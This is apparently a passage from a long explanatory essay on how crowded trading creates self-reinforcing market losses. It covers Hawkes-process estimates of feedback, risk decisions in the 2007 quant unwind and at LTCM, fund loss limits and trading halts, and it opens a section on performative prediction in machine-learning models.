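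The evidence had gaps. The CFTC assembled its futures data within weeks, but the SEC needed until mid-August to combine the stock exchanges' records because each exchange used its own format. The SEC then analyzed them mostly minute by minute, so it could have missed shorter events.

No record could show what would have happened without the fund group's order. The nervous market might have fallen anyway, and the same order might have done little harm on a calmer day. CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and listed bad news from Europe and disappearing liquidity as well as the sale. An investigator trying to separate the effect of the fund group's order from other causes would have to estimate how thousands of other accounts would have traded at prices that never occurred.

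## Testing whether activity is feeding on itself

Investigators of the flash crash had account records, but a firm losing money today has only its own results and public market data. If it can't run experiments, it can still use statistical detectors. Some estimate when the behavior of returns changed, and others use the timing of trades or price changes to estimate how often one event triggers another.

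### Change-point and regime-switching models

A change-point model divides a record into stretches and estimates the date of each break, along with the average and volatility on either side. A simple version, the cumulative sum, can run every day. Suppose a strategy has earned an average of 0.1% a day, and the firm wants to know quickly if the average drops to −0.3%. The halfway point is −0.1%. Each day the firm adds any shortfall below that point to a running total and subtracts any excess, but never lets the total go below zero:

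C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) − 0.1 − r_t)

where r_t is the day's return in percent. The firm investigates when C passes 2. In the first case below, another fund is liquidating similar positions and finishes on day 4. In the second, the strategy has permanently stopped working.

| Day | Return in a liquidation | Running total | Return after a lasting change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6% | 0.5 | −0.6% | 0.5 |
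| 2 | −0.8% | 1.2 | −0.8% | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.5% | 1.6 | −0.5% | 1.6 |
| 4 | −0.9% | 2.4 (alarm) | −0.9% | 2.4 (alarm) |
| 5 | +1.5% | 0.8 | −0.3% | 2.6 |
| 6 | +0.9% | 0 | −0.5% | 3.0 |

The alarm comes on day 4 in both cases. The returns up to that point are identical, so no method that uses only these returns could distinguish the cases. Lowering the threshold to 1 would trigger the alarm on day 2 but cause more false alarms, and it would not reveal the cause any sooner.

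A regime-switching model assumes that the market switches between a few states, each with its own average return and volatility. It estimates the probability of being in each state today and of staying there tomorrow. If a firm puts the chance of being in the bad state at 5% and then has a loss five times as likely in that state as in the good one, the probability rises to 21%. If the bad state has a 95% chance of continuing each day, it lasts 20 days on average.

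The 20-day forecast is based on past episodes. If those were all recessions, a firm deciding whether to wait can learn little from it about how long a liquidation will last. Statisticians also use "regime" for any period with stable statistical properties, whatever caused it, so a crowd's trades can cause a switch between regimes in this sense.

### The Hawkes process

The exact times of events contain information that daily returns lack. If trades trigger other trades, events will arrive in clusters with typical delays between them. The Hawkes process, which seismologists use to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks, is a model of such clusters. Its intensity λ(t), the expected number of events per minute at time t, is

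λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i), summed over all events before t

Here μ is the rate at which events arrive from outside, t_i is the time of an earlier event, and the kernel φ gives the extra intensity remaining at a given time after that event. A common choice is φ(s) = n × β × e^(−βs), where 1/β is the memory time, the average delay between an event and those it triggers directly. With μ = 2 per minute, n = 0.8 and a memory time of one minute, a first event raises the intensity from 2 to 2.8 per minute. If no other event occurs, the intensity falls to about 2.3 a minute later.

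The branching ratio n is the average number of events that one event triggers directly, and equals the total area under φ. If n = 0.8, an outside event triggers 0.8 events on average, those trigger 0.64, and so on:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

At n = 0.8, each outside event yields five events in total, four of which are internally generated. The internally generated share of all events equals n as long as μ is constant and n is below 1. Each outside event yields ten events at n = 0.9 and a hundred at n = 0.99. At n = 1, called the critical point, the sum has no finite value.

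This is the same series as the one for loop gain, but loop gain relates one price change to the next, while n counts events and usually ignores their size and direction. A purchase that triggers a sale raises n just as much as a sale that triggers another sale, so a high n doesn't necessarily mean that prices are spiralling downwards.

Activity can also be internally generated without a crowd. One fund can create a cluster by splitting an order into fifty trades, and market makers create clusters when they adjust their quotes after each trade. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) fits the model to messages from CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, and finds n = 0.798 with a memory of about 167 microseconds. At that speed, the model measures how computers react to one another, which is little evidence of whether funds share a portfolio that takes weeks to sell.

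### Is the market always near the critical point?

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) used the branching ratio to measure reflexivity in E-mini futures from 1998 to 2010. Their events were 24 million changes in the mid-price, the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. They fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes and held the outside rate constant within each window.

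Filimonov and Sornette's estimate of n was about 0.3 until early 2000, reached 0.6 in 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. If n is read as the share of price changes triggered by earlier ones, that share had risen to more than 70%. They linked the increase to the spread of algorithmic trading. To check that n was not just measuring how busy the market was, they scattered each day's events at random over the day. The estimates for these shuffled data were clearly lower.

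They also proposed n as a warning signal. On 27 April 2010, when a rating agency downgraded Greek debt and prices fell sharply, n stayed in its normal range. During the flash crash nine days later, n was already unusually high at around 14:30, before the steepest fall, and peaked at 0.95. But two events are too few to tell how often the signal gives false alarms. The threshold was the level that 95% of readings stay below, so with a reading every five minutes, about four of the 81 readings on an ordinary day would exceed it.

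In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) disputed the increase. Using data on the same contract from 1998 to 2011, they joined the trading hours of each two-month period into one record and replaced the exponential kernel with a power law, which fades much more slowly. Their estimates stayed close to 1 throughout. They concluded that markets had always been near the critical point and that only the speed of reactions had changed.

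They attribute the earlier result to short windows, which miss slow reactions. Under the power law they found for delays of up to about 1,000 seconds, the share of triggered events that arrive more than T seconds later is roughly (τ/T)^0.15, where τ is the shortest reaction time. If τ is one second, 32% of the triggered events arrive after more than half an hour. If it is one millisecond, only 12% do. Faster trading would therefore raise the estimate of n from a 30-minute window even if the total feedback stayed the same. Hardiman and colleagues simulated a market in which n stayed at 1 while reactions got steadily faster, then analyzed it with Filimonov and Sornette's method. The estimates started well below 1 and rose over the years, much like the published ones.

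The simulation shows that the increase could be an artefact of the window. It does not show that the real market had n = 1, because the simulated market had that value by construction.

### When the outside rate varies

The main objection to estimates near 1 is that they assume outside causes trigger events at a constant rate over two months. If news and ordinary trading are heavier on some days than others, events will cluster on the busy days without triggering one another. An analyst who assumes a constant rate will mistake those clusters for feedback.

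A shortcut that Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, introduced makes the error easy to calculate. It uses only the number of events in equal windows of time:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of counts)

Independent events arriving at a constant rate have a variance equal to their mean, which gives n = 0. With n = 0.8, the variance in long windows is 25 times the mean. Now suppose events never trigger each other, but arrive at 2 per minute on quiet days and 10 per minute on equally common busy days. The true n is zero, but the formula gives these estimates:

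| Length of window | Mean count | Variance of counts | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 22 | 0.48 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 1,660 | 0.81 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 57,960 | 0.92 |

The estimate gets closer to 1 as the window gets longer. But analysts need long windows to detect slow feedback, so reducing one bias increases the other.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, demonstrated the error with the full model. They simulated independent events at a constant rate within each day, set to match the real number of E-mini price changes on that day. The true n was zero, but the fitted value stayed around 1 for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012. In another simulation, n was 0.5 throughout, but the outside rate differed between the two halves of the record. The fitted value was 0.9 when the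 rates differed by 40% and 1 when they differed by 60%. Real activity varied more than this, by a factor of two to five within two months.

The usual test of fit uses the fitted intensity to rescale time so that, if the model is right, events arrive independently at a constant rate. The simulated records passed this test even though the model was wrong.

Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual daily pattern, in which trading is busiest near the open and close. Filimonov and Sornette replied that an average day is a poor guide to any particular day. On 18 September 2007, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75% when investors had expected 5%, and trading surged at about 14:00. A correction based on the average day would count much of that surge as feedback, although public news caused it.

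Filimonov and Sornette identify other sources of error. Data providers often received price changes in packets and stamped them with nearly the same time, which created artificial clusters. In one simulation, this alone produced an estimate of 0.86 from independent events. Fitting software can also stop at a solution that is not the best one. For March and April 2001, they found one solution with n = 1.11 and a better-fitting one with n = 0.08.

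### Letting the outside rate change

The natural remedy is to estimate a changing outside rate μ(t) together with the feedback. One method, expectation maximization, starts from a guess and calculates the probability that each event came from outside, which is μ(t) divided by the total intensity λ(t). If the outside rate is 2 per minute and the total intensity is 10 per minute, that probability is 20%. The method then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the outside rate and the kernel, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

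In *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017) used a different statistical method to fit an outside rate that can jump after economic announcements. On Nikkei 225 mini futures, their model fitted better than versions with a constant or slowly changing rate, and they found that the choice of outside rate was critical for estimating n. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) argued in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* that earlier estimates near 1 came from untreated trends, shocks and shifts in the data. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021) later studied the E-mini and the euro-dollar exchange rate in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, and found that n depended little on the length of the window. This counts against Hardiman and colleagues' explanation,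 because estimates should rise with the length of the window if short windows miss slow feedback.

But a flexible outside rate can hide real feedback. If μ(t) can follow every rise and fall in activity, it leaves nothing for the kernel to explain, and the estimate of n drops towards zero. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledged this danger themselves in 2013. Suppose a sale on Monday leads other funds to sell gradually over the following two weeks. An analyst who lets the outside rate change from day to day will attribute most of that selling to outside news. For a firm worried about crowding, this is the more dangerous mistake, because funds that rebalance slowly produce this kind of feedback.

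A recent result suggests that neither side can settle the dispute by collecting more of the same data. Herrera-Marín (2026) proves in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* that slow feedback and outside arrivals can produce nearly the same pattern in a finite record. Halving the error of a typical statistical estimate takes four times as much data. With the kernel that Hardiman and colleagues found for long delays, Herrera-Marín's formula implies that it would take about 19 times as much in the worst case. A two-month record would have to grow to more than three years, and the market would change in that time.

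A companion paper, *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (Herrera-Marín, 2026), offers a quick check for estimates of n close to 1. An analyst multiplies the number of events N by (1 − n)². If the result is around 1 or less, the analyst cannot tell from the data how far the market is from the critical point. The E-mini's mid-price changed 454,499 times in February and March 2009, so an estimate of 0.99 would score 45, while 0.999 would score only 0.45. The check does not detect a varying outside rate, so n can be wrong even when the score is high.

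The evidence against a market permanently at n = 1 is stronger than the evidence for any particular lower value. The outside rate changes in real trading, and by enough to produce the estimates near 1 by itself. But the lower estimates depend on how freely the analyst lets that rate change, so an estimate of n = 0.75 does not prove that 25% of price changes came from news.

### Looking for a temporary episode

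During a sell-off, a firm cares more about whether feedback has recently strengthened than about the market's long-run average. Sornette's *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) combines the Hawkes model with a search for change points. In his simulations, n is normally 0.65 but rises to 1.35 for eight memory times, then falls back. While n is above 1, each event triggers more than one other on average, so activity grows exponentially, but it stays finite because the episode ends. When he fitted a single constant n to such records, the median estimate was 0.96, although n averaged only 0.79 over time. Estimates near 1 could therefore also come from short bursts of strong feedback in a market that is usually far from the critical point.

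Sornette compares four explanations of a burst: no change, a temporary rise in n, a temporary rise in the outside rate, and both rises together. The comparison penalizes extra parameters, so a more complicated explanation must fit much better to be chosen. The delays between events distinguish feedback from an outside surge, because triggered events follow earlier ones at typical intervals, while outside events arrive regardless of what came before.

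Sornette tested the method on simulations and on the 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea. When a burst of activity came purely from outside, the method wrongly reported feedback in fewer than 1% of simulations. In another set of simulations, it detected real feedback 78% of the time when he supplied the correct memory time and 65% of the time when he had to estimate it. A wrong memory time can make an outside burst look like feedback. The method's accuracy on market data, where reactions take anywhere from microseconds to weeks, has yet to be shown.

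### Sorting price jumps by their shape

Another approach is to examine large price jumps individually. If news causes a jump, activity in a calm market should rise suddenly and then fade, whereas if traders are reacting to one another, activity should build up before the jump. Marcaccioli and colleagues, in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021), compared jumps that followed news with jumps that did not. Volatility rose abruptly when there was news. When there was none, it accelerated before the jump and took longer to fade afterwards. An analyst can therefore use the pattern of volatility around a jump to classify it without a news feed.

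Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Riding Wavelets*, sort jumps without using news labels. They describe the returns around each jump with wavelets, which measure how much a series varies at different time scales and when. Besides the build-up of activity, they found it useful to look at whether the price reverses after the jump and whether it continues a trend. They also argue that contagion between stocks causes a significant fraction of joint jumps, in which several stocks jump within the same minute. Joint jumps are the most relevant kind for a firm because an unwind moves many stocks at once. Market-wide announcements do too, so the firm should first exclude the minutes around them.

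News records are an imperfect standard for judging these methods. A jump with no matching headline may still have an external cause, such as an investor trading on private information or a story the news service missed. Journalists also write stories to explain price moves, so a headline does not prove that news caused the jump. Scheduled news can also be preceded by a build-up. Filimonov and Sornette note that trading often freezes and orders disappear just before an announcement.

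High accuracy can also mislead when one kind of jump is rare. *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) reports that jumps caused by news are rare. Suppose news causes 100 out of 1,000 jumps, and a method classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It labels 260 jumps as news, but news caused only 80 of them. Labelling every jump internal would be right 90% of the time but would reveal nothing about any particular jump. A firm should therefore check how often each label is right as well as the method's overall accuracy.

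Some of the evidence arrives too late for a quick decision. When a price jumps, a firm can see whether activity had been building up, but not how fast it will fade or whether the price will reverse. Sornette's method has a similar delay. In his simulations, it dated the end of an episode to within one memory time in 87% of cases, but the beginning in only 54%, because there are few events at the start. With the complete record of the MERS outbreak, it showed that transmission had collapsed by 28 May, about two weeks before the standard indicator did, but using it during the outbreak would have gained only a few days.

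## Deciding whether to hold, cut, retrain or stop

A fund that is losing money usually has to act before it can find out why. On the evening of Thursday 9 August 2007, the manager of a quantitative share fund could keep the portfolio, sell some or all of it, refit the model or switch it off. Much of the evidence that an unwind had caused the losses came only with Friday's rebound.

### The same week with borrowed money

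Khandani and Lo calculated what their contrarian rule would have earned that week at 8:1 leverage, which multiplies its basic returns by four.

| Date | Return | Total since Monday, by addition | Total since Monday, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 6 August | +2.01% | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| Tue 7 August | −4.64% | −2.6% | −2.7% |
| Wed 8 August | −11.33% | −14.0% | −13.7% |
| Thu 9 August | −11.43% | −25.4% | −23.6% |
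| Fri 10 August | +23.67% | −1.72% | −5.52% |

A manager who ran the rule all week lost 1.72% by simple addition, or 5.52% compounded, while one who sold everything at Thursday's close lost about 25%.

The two totals correspond to different ways of managing the portfolio. Adding the daily returns gives the result for a manager who resets the portfolio to the same dollar size each day, regardless of gains or losses. For every $100 of capital on Monday, that fund still had $800 of positions on Thursday evening but only about $75 of capital, so its leverage had risen to 10.7:1. Compounding the returns gives the result for a manager who keeps leverage at 8:1 by shrinking the positions as capital falls. At the start of Friday, that fund's positions were 24% smaller than at the start of the week, so it gained less from the rebound. The 3.8-point gap between the two results is the net return lost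 by cutting positions gradually.

Selling everything on Tuesday evening would have cost the fund only 0.9 percentage points more than holding all week, and the fund would have avoided the worst two days. But Tuesday's loss was only 2.2 standard deviations. If returns follow a normal distribution, a loss that large occurs about three times a year, and a manager who sold everything each time would incur high trading costs.

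The simulation leaves out those costs. The rule also selects new stocks every day, so "holding" here means continuing to run the model. Khandani and Lo add that if nothing fixes the portfolio's overall size, the rule tends to take larger positions after a large loss, because the price moves that caused the loss also strengthen its signal. A manager who keeps running such a model unchanged during an unwind therefore tends to increase the bet.

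### How sure a firm must be to hold

On Thursday evening, the 25% already lost is the same whatever the manager does next. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the losses come from an unwind that is about to end;
- G, the gain from holding if they do;
- L, the further loss from holding if the strategy has permanently stopped working, including the cost of selling later;
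- c, the cost of selling everything now.

Suppose that L is 20% of Monday's capital and c is 2%. Both figures are invented. At 8:1, a cost of 2% means losing 0.25% on every dollar of positions. With Friday's actual return as G, the outcomes are:

| | Temporary unwind | Regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | +23.7% | −20% |
| Sell everything | −2% | −2% |

Holding has the better average result if p × G − (1 − p) × L is greater than −c, which means

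p > (L − c)/(G + L)

Here the threshold is 18/43.7, or 41%. A manager who thinks an unwind is at least as likely as a regime change should therefore hold. But nobody knew on Thursday that the rebound would be so large, and the threshold is sensitive to both guesses:

| Further loss after a regime change | Threshold if the expected recovery is 23.7% | Threshold if it is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 36% |
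| 20% | 41% | 56% |
| 40% | 60% | 73% |

The firm needs only enough evidence to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. It should raise its estimate of p if the fund's long and short positions are both losing while the market index is calm, and lower it if the losses also appear in stocks that similar funds do not trade.

Selling half the portfolio gives roughly the average of the two rows, so it rarely has the best expected result. But it makes the fund more likely to survive if the manager is wrong, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

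### When lenders remove the choice

The calculation assumes the fund can hold until prices recover. Khandani and Lo suggest some funds cut their positions before Thursday's opening because they had exceeded their lenders' limits. Suppose there is a 50% chance, even in a temporary unwind, that lenders will force the fund to sell before the rebound, after a further loss of 15%. The average gain from holding through an unwind then falls from 23.7% to 4.3%, and the probability of an unwind above which holding is better rises from 41% to 74%. A manager who is 60% sure of an unwind should therefore hold if the fund can wait for the rebound, but sell if it faces this risk of a forced sale.

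Selling also adds to the crowd's effect on prices. Khandani and Lo describe the cuts before Thursday as "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many managers made them at once. Under the square-root law, ten equal funds selling together move prices about 3.2 times as far as one fund selling alone. Each fund bears part of the resulting loss and imposes the rest on everyone with similar holdings. A manager who expects the others to sell tomorrow has a reason to sell today, even if everyone agrees that the strategy still works.

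### Long-Term Capital Management

In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was probably right about many of its trades but could no longer wait for them to pay off. The bond trader John Meriwether ran it with a group that included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund bought assets that looked cheap and shorted close substitutes that looked expensive. In August 1997 it had $126 billion of assets and $6.7 billion of its own capital, MacKenzie reports in *Arbitrage*, a chapter of his history of finance theory.

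One of LTCM's trades involved Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that divided the income of a single business in a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied, so LTCM shorted them and bought Shell. During the 1998 crisis the premium rose above 17%, although the division of income had not changed. The premium disappeared in the spring of 2001, so an investor able to hold the position until then would have made a good profit.

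MacKenzie argues that imitation made LTCM's position dangerous. Rivals had already been copying its partners when they worked at Salomon Brothers. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, told MacKenzie that when less experienced traders saw Meriwether buy a bond that their own models rated as barely attractive, they adjusted the models until the results matched his judgment. Models adjusted this way are not independent evidence that a trade is good.

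LTCM tried to hide its trades, for example by using different banks for the two halves of a position. Competitors still worked out many of them. In January 1998 a new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. MacKenzie calls the result a "superportfolio" of partly overlapping positions held by many firms. At first, imitation probably helped LTCM by making prices converge sooner, but it also made new opportunities harder to find.

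The selling started for reasons unrelated to whether the trades were sound. In July 1998 Salomon's new owner closed its American arbitrage desk, which had lost about $200 million that year. Costas Kaplanis, Salomon's head of global arbitrage, told MacKenzie that another desk carried out the liquidation and, because it wasn't accountable for the losses, sold faster than it otherwise would have. Russia then defaulted on its domestic debt on 17 August. As losses spread, several kinds of pressure pushed other holders to sell:

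- senior managers at banks grew nervous about the losses and did not want to risk larger ones;
- hedge funds expected their investors to withdraw money after losses of about 15%;
- trading desks reached limits based on value-at-risk, an estimate of likely losses that rises when prices become more volatile;
- lenders demanded more collateral.

In normal times, the correlations between LTCM's positions were 0.1 or lower. LTCM used about 0.3 in its risk analyses to be safe, but in the crisis the correlations rose to about 0.7, and the fund lost 44% of its capital in August. For 20 equally risky positions, a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 makes the whole portfolio 2.2 times as volatile, even if no position becomes riskier. A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 makes it about 1.5 times as volatile.

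LTCM still had about $4 billion of working capital, and its investors had agreed to leave their money in the fund for at least three years. On 2 September Meriwether wrote to them that the wider price gaps were an excellent opportunity and invited them to invest more. The letter was on the internet within minutes. Hurricanes had become no more likely or destructive, but the price of hurricane bonds fell by 20% that day because traders knew LTCM owned them and might have to sell.

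LTCM's agreements with its banks required it to hand over collateral when market prices moved against it. Because few trades were taking place, the banks could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and a bank that feared LTCM would fail gained by choosing one that gave it more collateral. LTCM's partners estimated that such valuations cost it about $1 billion on index options, nearly half of September's losses. The banks therefore helped set the prices that determined when they could take away LTCM's option to hold.

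MacKenzie accepts that the Russian default caused a general rush into safe, easily traded assets, which would have hurt LTCM even without imitators. Nobody knows exactly what the superportfolio contained. Much of his evidence comes from interviews with LTCM's partners and other arbitrage traders, who had reason to prefer an explanation based on other people's selling. But that explanation accounts better than the rush to safety for why trades with almost nothing in common economically lost money at the same time.

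In July 2026, Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that specialized in AI companies, faced a similar problem. Reuters' *Citadel steps in to rescue AI-focused hedge fund after massive losses* reports that the fund lost 67% that month and had to unwind most of a $16 billion share portfolio. Citadel, a rival, bought much of the portfolio, and many of the stocks later recovered. According to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*, one person familiar with the matter said the fund's lenders had pressured it. Other reports say lenders had demanded more collateral, but The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness' stock holdings* (2026) calls this unclear.

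The discount exceeded 10%, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*. In the decision table above, selling cost only 0.25% of the value of each position. If the fund in that table had to accept 10% less on its long positions, the sale would cost 40% of its original capital, more than half of what it had left. Selling everything therefore limits losses cheaply only while buyers will still pay close to the market price.

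### Loss limits that act together

Hindustan Times reports that many multi-strategy hedge funds make a trading team start closing positions once it has lost more than 5%, and may shut the team down if it loses more than 7.5%. At 8:1 leverage, the team reaches the first limit when its positions move 0.63% against it and the second when they move 0.94%, a difference of only 0.31 percentage points.

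Each limit makes sense for the fund that sets it, since it stops one stubborn manager from doing serious damage. The limits become dangerous when teams at different funds hold the same positions. Suppose three teams have 8:1 leverage, outside news moves their shared positions 0.3% against them, and each team that sells moves prices by another 0.25%. For simplicity, assume also that a team closes all its positions as soon as its loss passes 5%.

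| Team | Loss before the news | After the news | After A sells | After B sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 5.4%, sells | | |
| B | 1% | 3.4% | 5.4%, sells | |
| C | 0% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.4%, sells |

The news alone would have forced only team A to sell. Team C had no earlier losses and a comfortable margin, but it has to sell because of the other two. In a March 2026 paper, the hedge fund Adapt Investment Managers described a similar chain, in which the liquidation of a small team sets off larger liquidations. Bloomberg reported on the paper during a market fall that June. The same article quotes Antoine Bracq of R-Squared Global, however, who thinks a concentrated failure is less likely today because central risk teams enforce tight limits in real time. Both can be right, because limits that make one large failure less likely can make many small, simultaneous sales more likely.

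Events in autumn 2026 fit the mechanism but don't show its size. According to CNA, market participants said several large multi-manager firms had cut leverage and dismissed losing teams. The founder of the quantitative fund Engineers Gate told clients that such funds repeatedly leave the same positions at once under stress, cash.ch reports. Ken Griffin, the head of Citadel, is sceptical of deleveraging as an all-purpose explanation. According to the newspaper column *متاعب صناديق التحوط تكشف مخاطر الأموال الساخنة* (روبنشتاين, 2026), he joked that he had seen the whole industry cut its leverage to zero at least 10,000 times in ten years. The column adds that large funds restrict withdrawals to limit forced selling, and that about a third of Citadel's capital is locked up for two years at a time.

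A multi-strategy fund can weaken the chain without abandoning its limits. Before ordering a sale, it can check whether its other teams hold the same positions. It can also transfer a closed team's portfolio to a central desk that sells it gradually. Selling gradually means the fund keeps the risk for longer, so the central desk needs its own limit.

### Why retraining can wait

During an unwind, the newest data reflect forced selling, and a model that weights them heavily will predict more of the same price moves. Between 7 and 9 August 2007, the contrarian rule without extra leverage lost an average of 2.28% a day. A model refitted to those three days would predict that falling stocks keep falling, and would reverse the portfolio. At 8:1 leverage, the reversed portfolio would have lost 23.67% on Friday 10 August. Together with the earlier losses, this would have left the fund down 49% for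 the week.

Using more data reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the firm averages the last 60 trading days, and the first 57 earned the rule's 2007 average of 0.13% a day. The three bad days pull the 60-day average down to 0.01%, and the strategy appears to have stopped working. If the firm deletes those three days but keeps Friday's gain of 5.92%, the average becomes 0.23%, which is far too high. A firm that excludes an unwind therefore has to exclude the rebound too.

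A workable rule for quarantining the data has five parts:

1. Start the quarantine when losses pass a limit set in advance and at least two signs point to a crowd, such as losses on both sides of a balanced portfolio and unusual volume in widely shared holdings.
2. Set its first day before the first large loss. In 2007 factor-related trading had increased from late July.
3. Mark the data instead of deleting them. They are poor evidence about the forecasts but good evidence for stress tests and for estimates of price impact.
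4. Freeze the forecasting model and record what it would have traded, whether or not the fund still trades.
5. End the quarantine once the fund's own exit is complete, most of its price impact has had time to fade, and volume in the shared holdings is back to normal. Set a maximum length at the start.

The maximum matters because a firm can use a quarantine as an excuse to ignore a real regime change. The firm can set the length from the strategy's own record. With a daily standard deviation of 0.52%, it needs 64 trading days before a fall in the average return from 0.13% to zero exceeds twice the sampling error. With the higher standard deviation of 2007, it needs 123. A firm that concludes after two weeks that the regime has changed is therefore relying on something other than average returns. A firm can trade at a reduced size while it waits for enough data.

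Re-baselining means replacing the data or performance against which the firm monitors its model. Before accepting a new baseline, the firm should be able to show that:

- the change has lasted beyond the end of its own selling and of any visible selling by others;
- it also appears where the crowd has little influence, such as after orders the firm withheld at random or in stocks too small for large funds;
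- there is a plausible cause that does not depend on the crowd, such as a new tax or a change in exchange rules;
- the new model beats the frozen one on later data that neither model used, and the result is the same with and without the quarantined days.

A test for sudden losses would miss a slow decline like that of the contrarian rule in the twelve years before August 2007, so slow declines need a separate check.

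### Limits and slower exits

Some controls work whatever the cause of the losses. The simplest is to limit each position by how long it would take to sell:

largest position = days allowed × share of volume × daily volume / number of similar funds

If a million shares trade each day and the firm allows itself five days to sell at 10% of volume, it can hold 500,000 shares. If it assumes that nine other funds of the same size would sell at the same time, it can hold only 50,000. The firm can set this limit by estimating the size of the crowd, without having to explain its losses. American law sets no such general limit for hedge funds. The closest rule for mutual funds, SEC Rule 22e-4, caps illiquid investments at 15% of a fund's net assets.

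Selling more slowly helps only until the sale is small enough relative to volume for the square-root law to hold, which typically means no more than about 20% of volume. Within that range, spreading a sale over four days instead of one does not change its impact, because volume over the period quadruples while volatility doubles, and the two effects cancel. Further delay only exposes the fund to more price changes, including those caused by competitors who sell first.

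The historical evidence favors slow exits but does not show how much the slow pace itself helped. After fourteen banks put $3.6 billion into LTCM in September 1998, they closed its portfolio gradually and finished by December 1999. MacKenzie reports that confidence began to return after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in October, so the slow pace was only one reason for the calmer market. Asianet Newsable reports that in 2026 Citadel used nearly 100 large negotiated trades to remove more than 80% of the risk it had taken over from Situational Awareness. Prices were recovering by then, which would have made any exit easier.

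### Order checks, kill switches and trading halts

Pre-trade limits reject an order before it reaches the exchange. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to run automatic checks that orders stay within credit limits and have reasonable prices and sizes. In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires similar checks from firms that trade by algorithm. Regulators amend such rules, so a firm should check the current text before relying on any threshold.

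These limits mainly stop errors. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC later penalized Knight for inadequate controls. An unwind is harder to block, because each order may be an ordinary size at a reasonable price. To block one, a firm would also need a limit on its total trading in one direction.

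A kill switch stops an algorithm and cancels its unexecuted orders. The same European regulation requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The switch leaves existing positions open, so a fund that has bought its long positions but not yet sold its shorts would be exposed to movements in the whole market. If many firms that supply liquidity stop together, those still trading face larger price movements, as they did in American shares in May 2010. For a model whose positions grow after losses, a switch that blocks new positions but allows reductions would be safer than a complete stop.

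Trading halts apply to all traders. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A separate plan, Limit Up-Limit Down, pauses a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a moving band, which for most large companies is 5% either side of the stock's recent average price.

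The evidence for halts is mixed. Prices steadied after the five-second pause in E-mini futures in 2010. Trading halted across the market on four days in March 2020, and the S&P 500 closed more than 7% down on three of them, though nobody can know how far it would have fallen without the halts.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund has to raise cash for its lenders by evening. If trading stops at 7%, the fund may not be able to sell in time, so it sells now and pushes the index closer to the limit. In January 2016, Chinese exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 7 January, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of the pause ending, and regulators suspended the system after four trading days. Worried investors might have sold anyway, but the 7% limit gave them a reason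 to hurry. Loss limits at hedge funds create the same incentive if competitors can guess them.

Neither the American market-wide halt nor the single-stock price bands would have done much in August 2007. The S&P 500's largest daily fall that week was less than 3%, far from the market-wide limit. The single-stock bands respond to large moves within minutes, but the contrarian portfolio's losses came from moderate price changes across thousands of stocks over whole days. A market-neutral fund can lose a quarter of its capital without triggering either, so it needs its own limits on leverage and position size before the losses start.

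## Applying the method to AI systems that influence their own data

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that recommends a quiet road after a concert may send so many drivers there that it becomes the slow route. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses both cases to introduce research on models that change the data they predict. When such a model becomes less accurate, its operator faces the same question as a fund after a losing week.

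When people act on a model's predictions, its measured accuracy can understate or overstate how good the model is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital model that flags patients likely to be readmitted. Staff arrange extra care, the patient stays well, and the prediction counts as an error even though it was useful. If doctors instead withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct.

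### Performative prediction

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a source the model cannot affect. Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops this assumption. Deploying a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) produces data with the distribution D(θ), so a different model would produce different data. Models are evaluated in this framework by their performative risk, their average error on data from D(θ).

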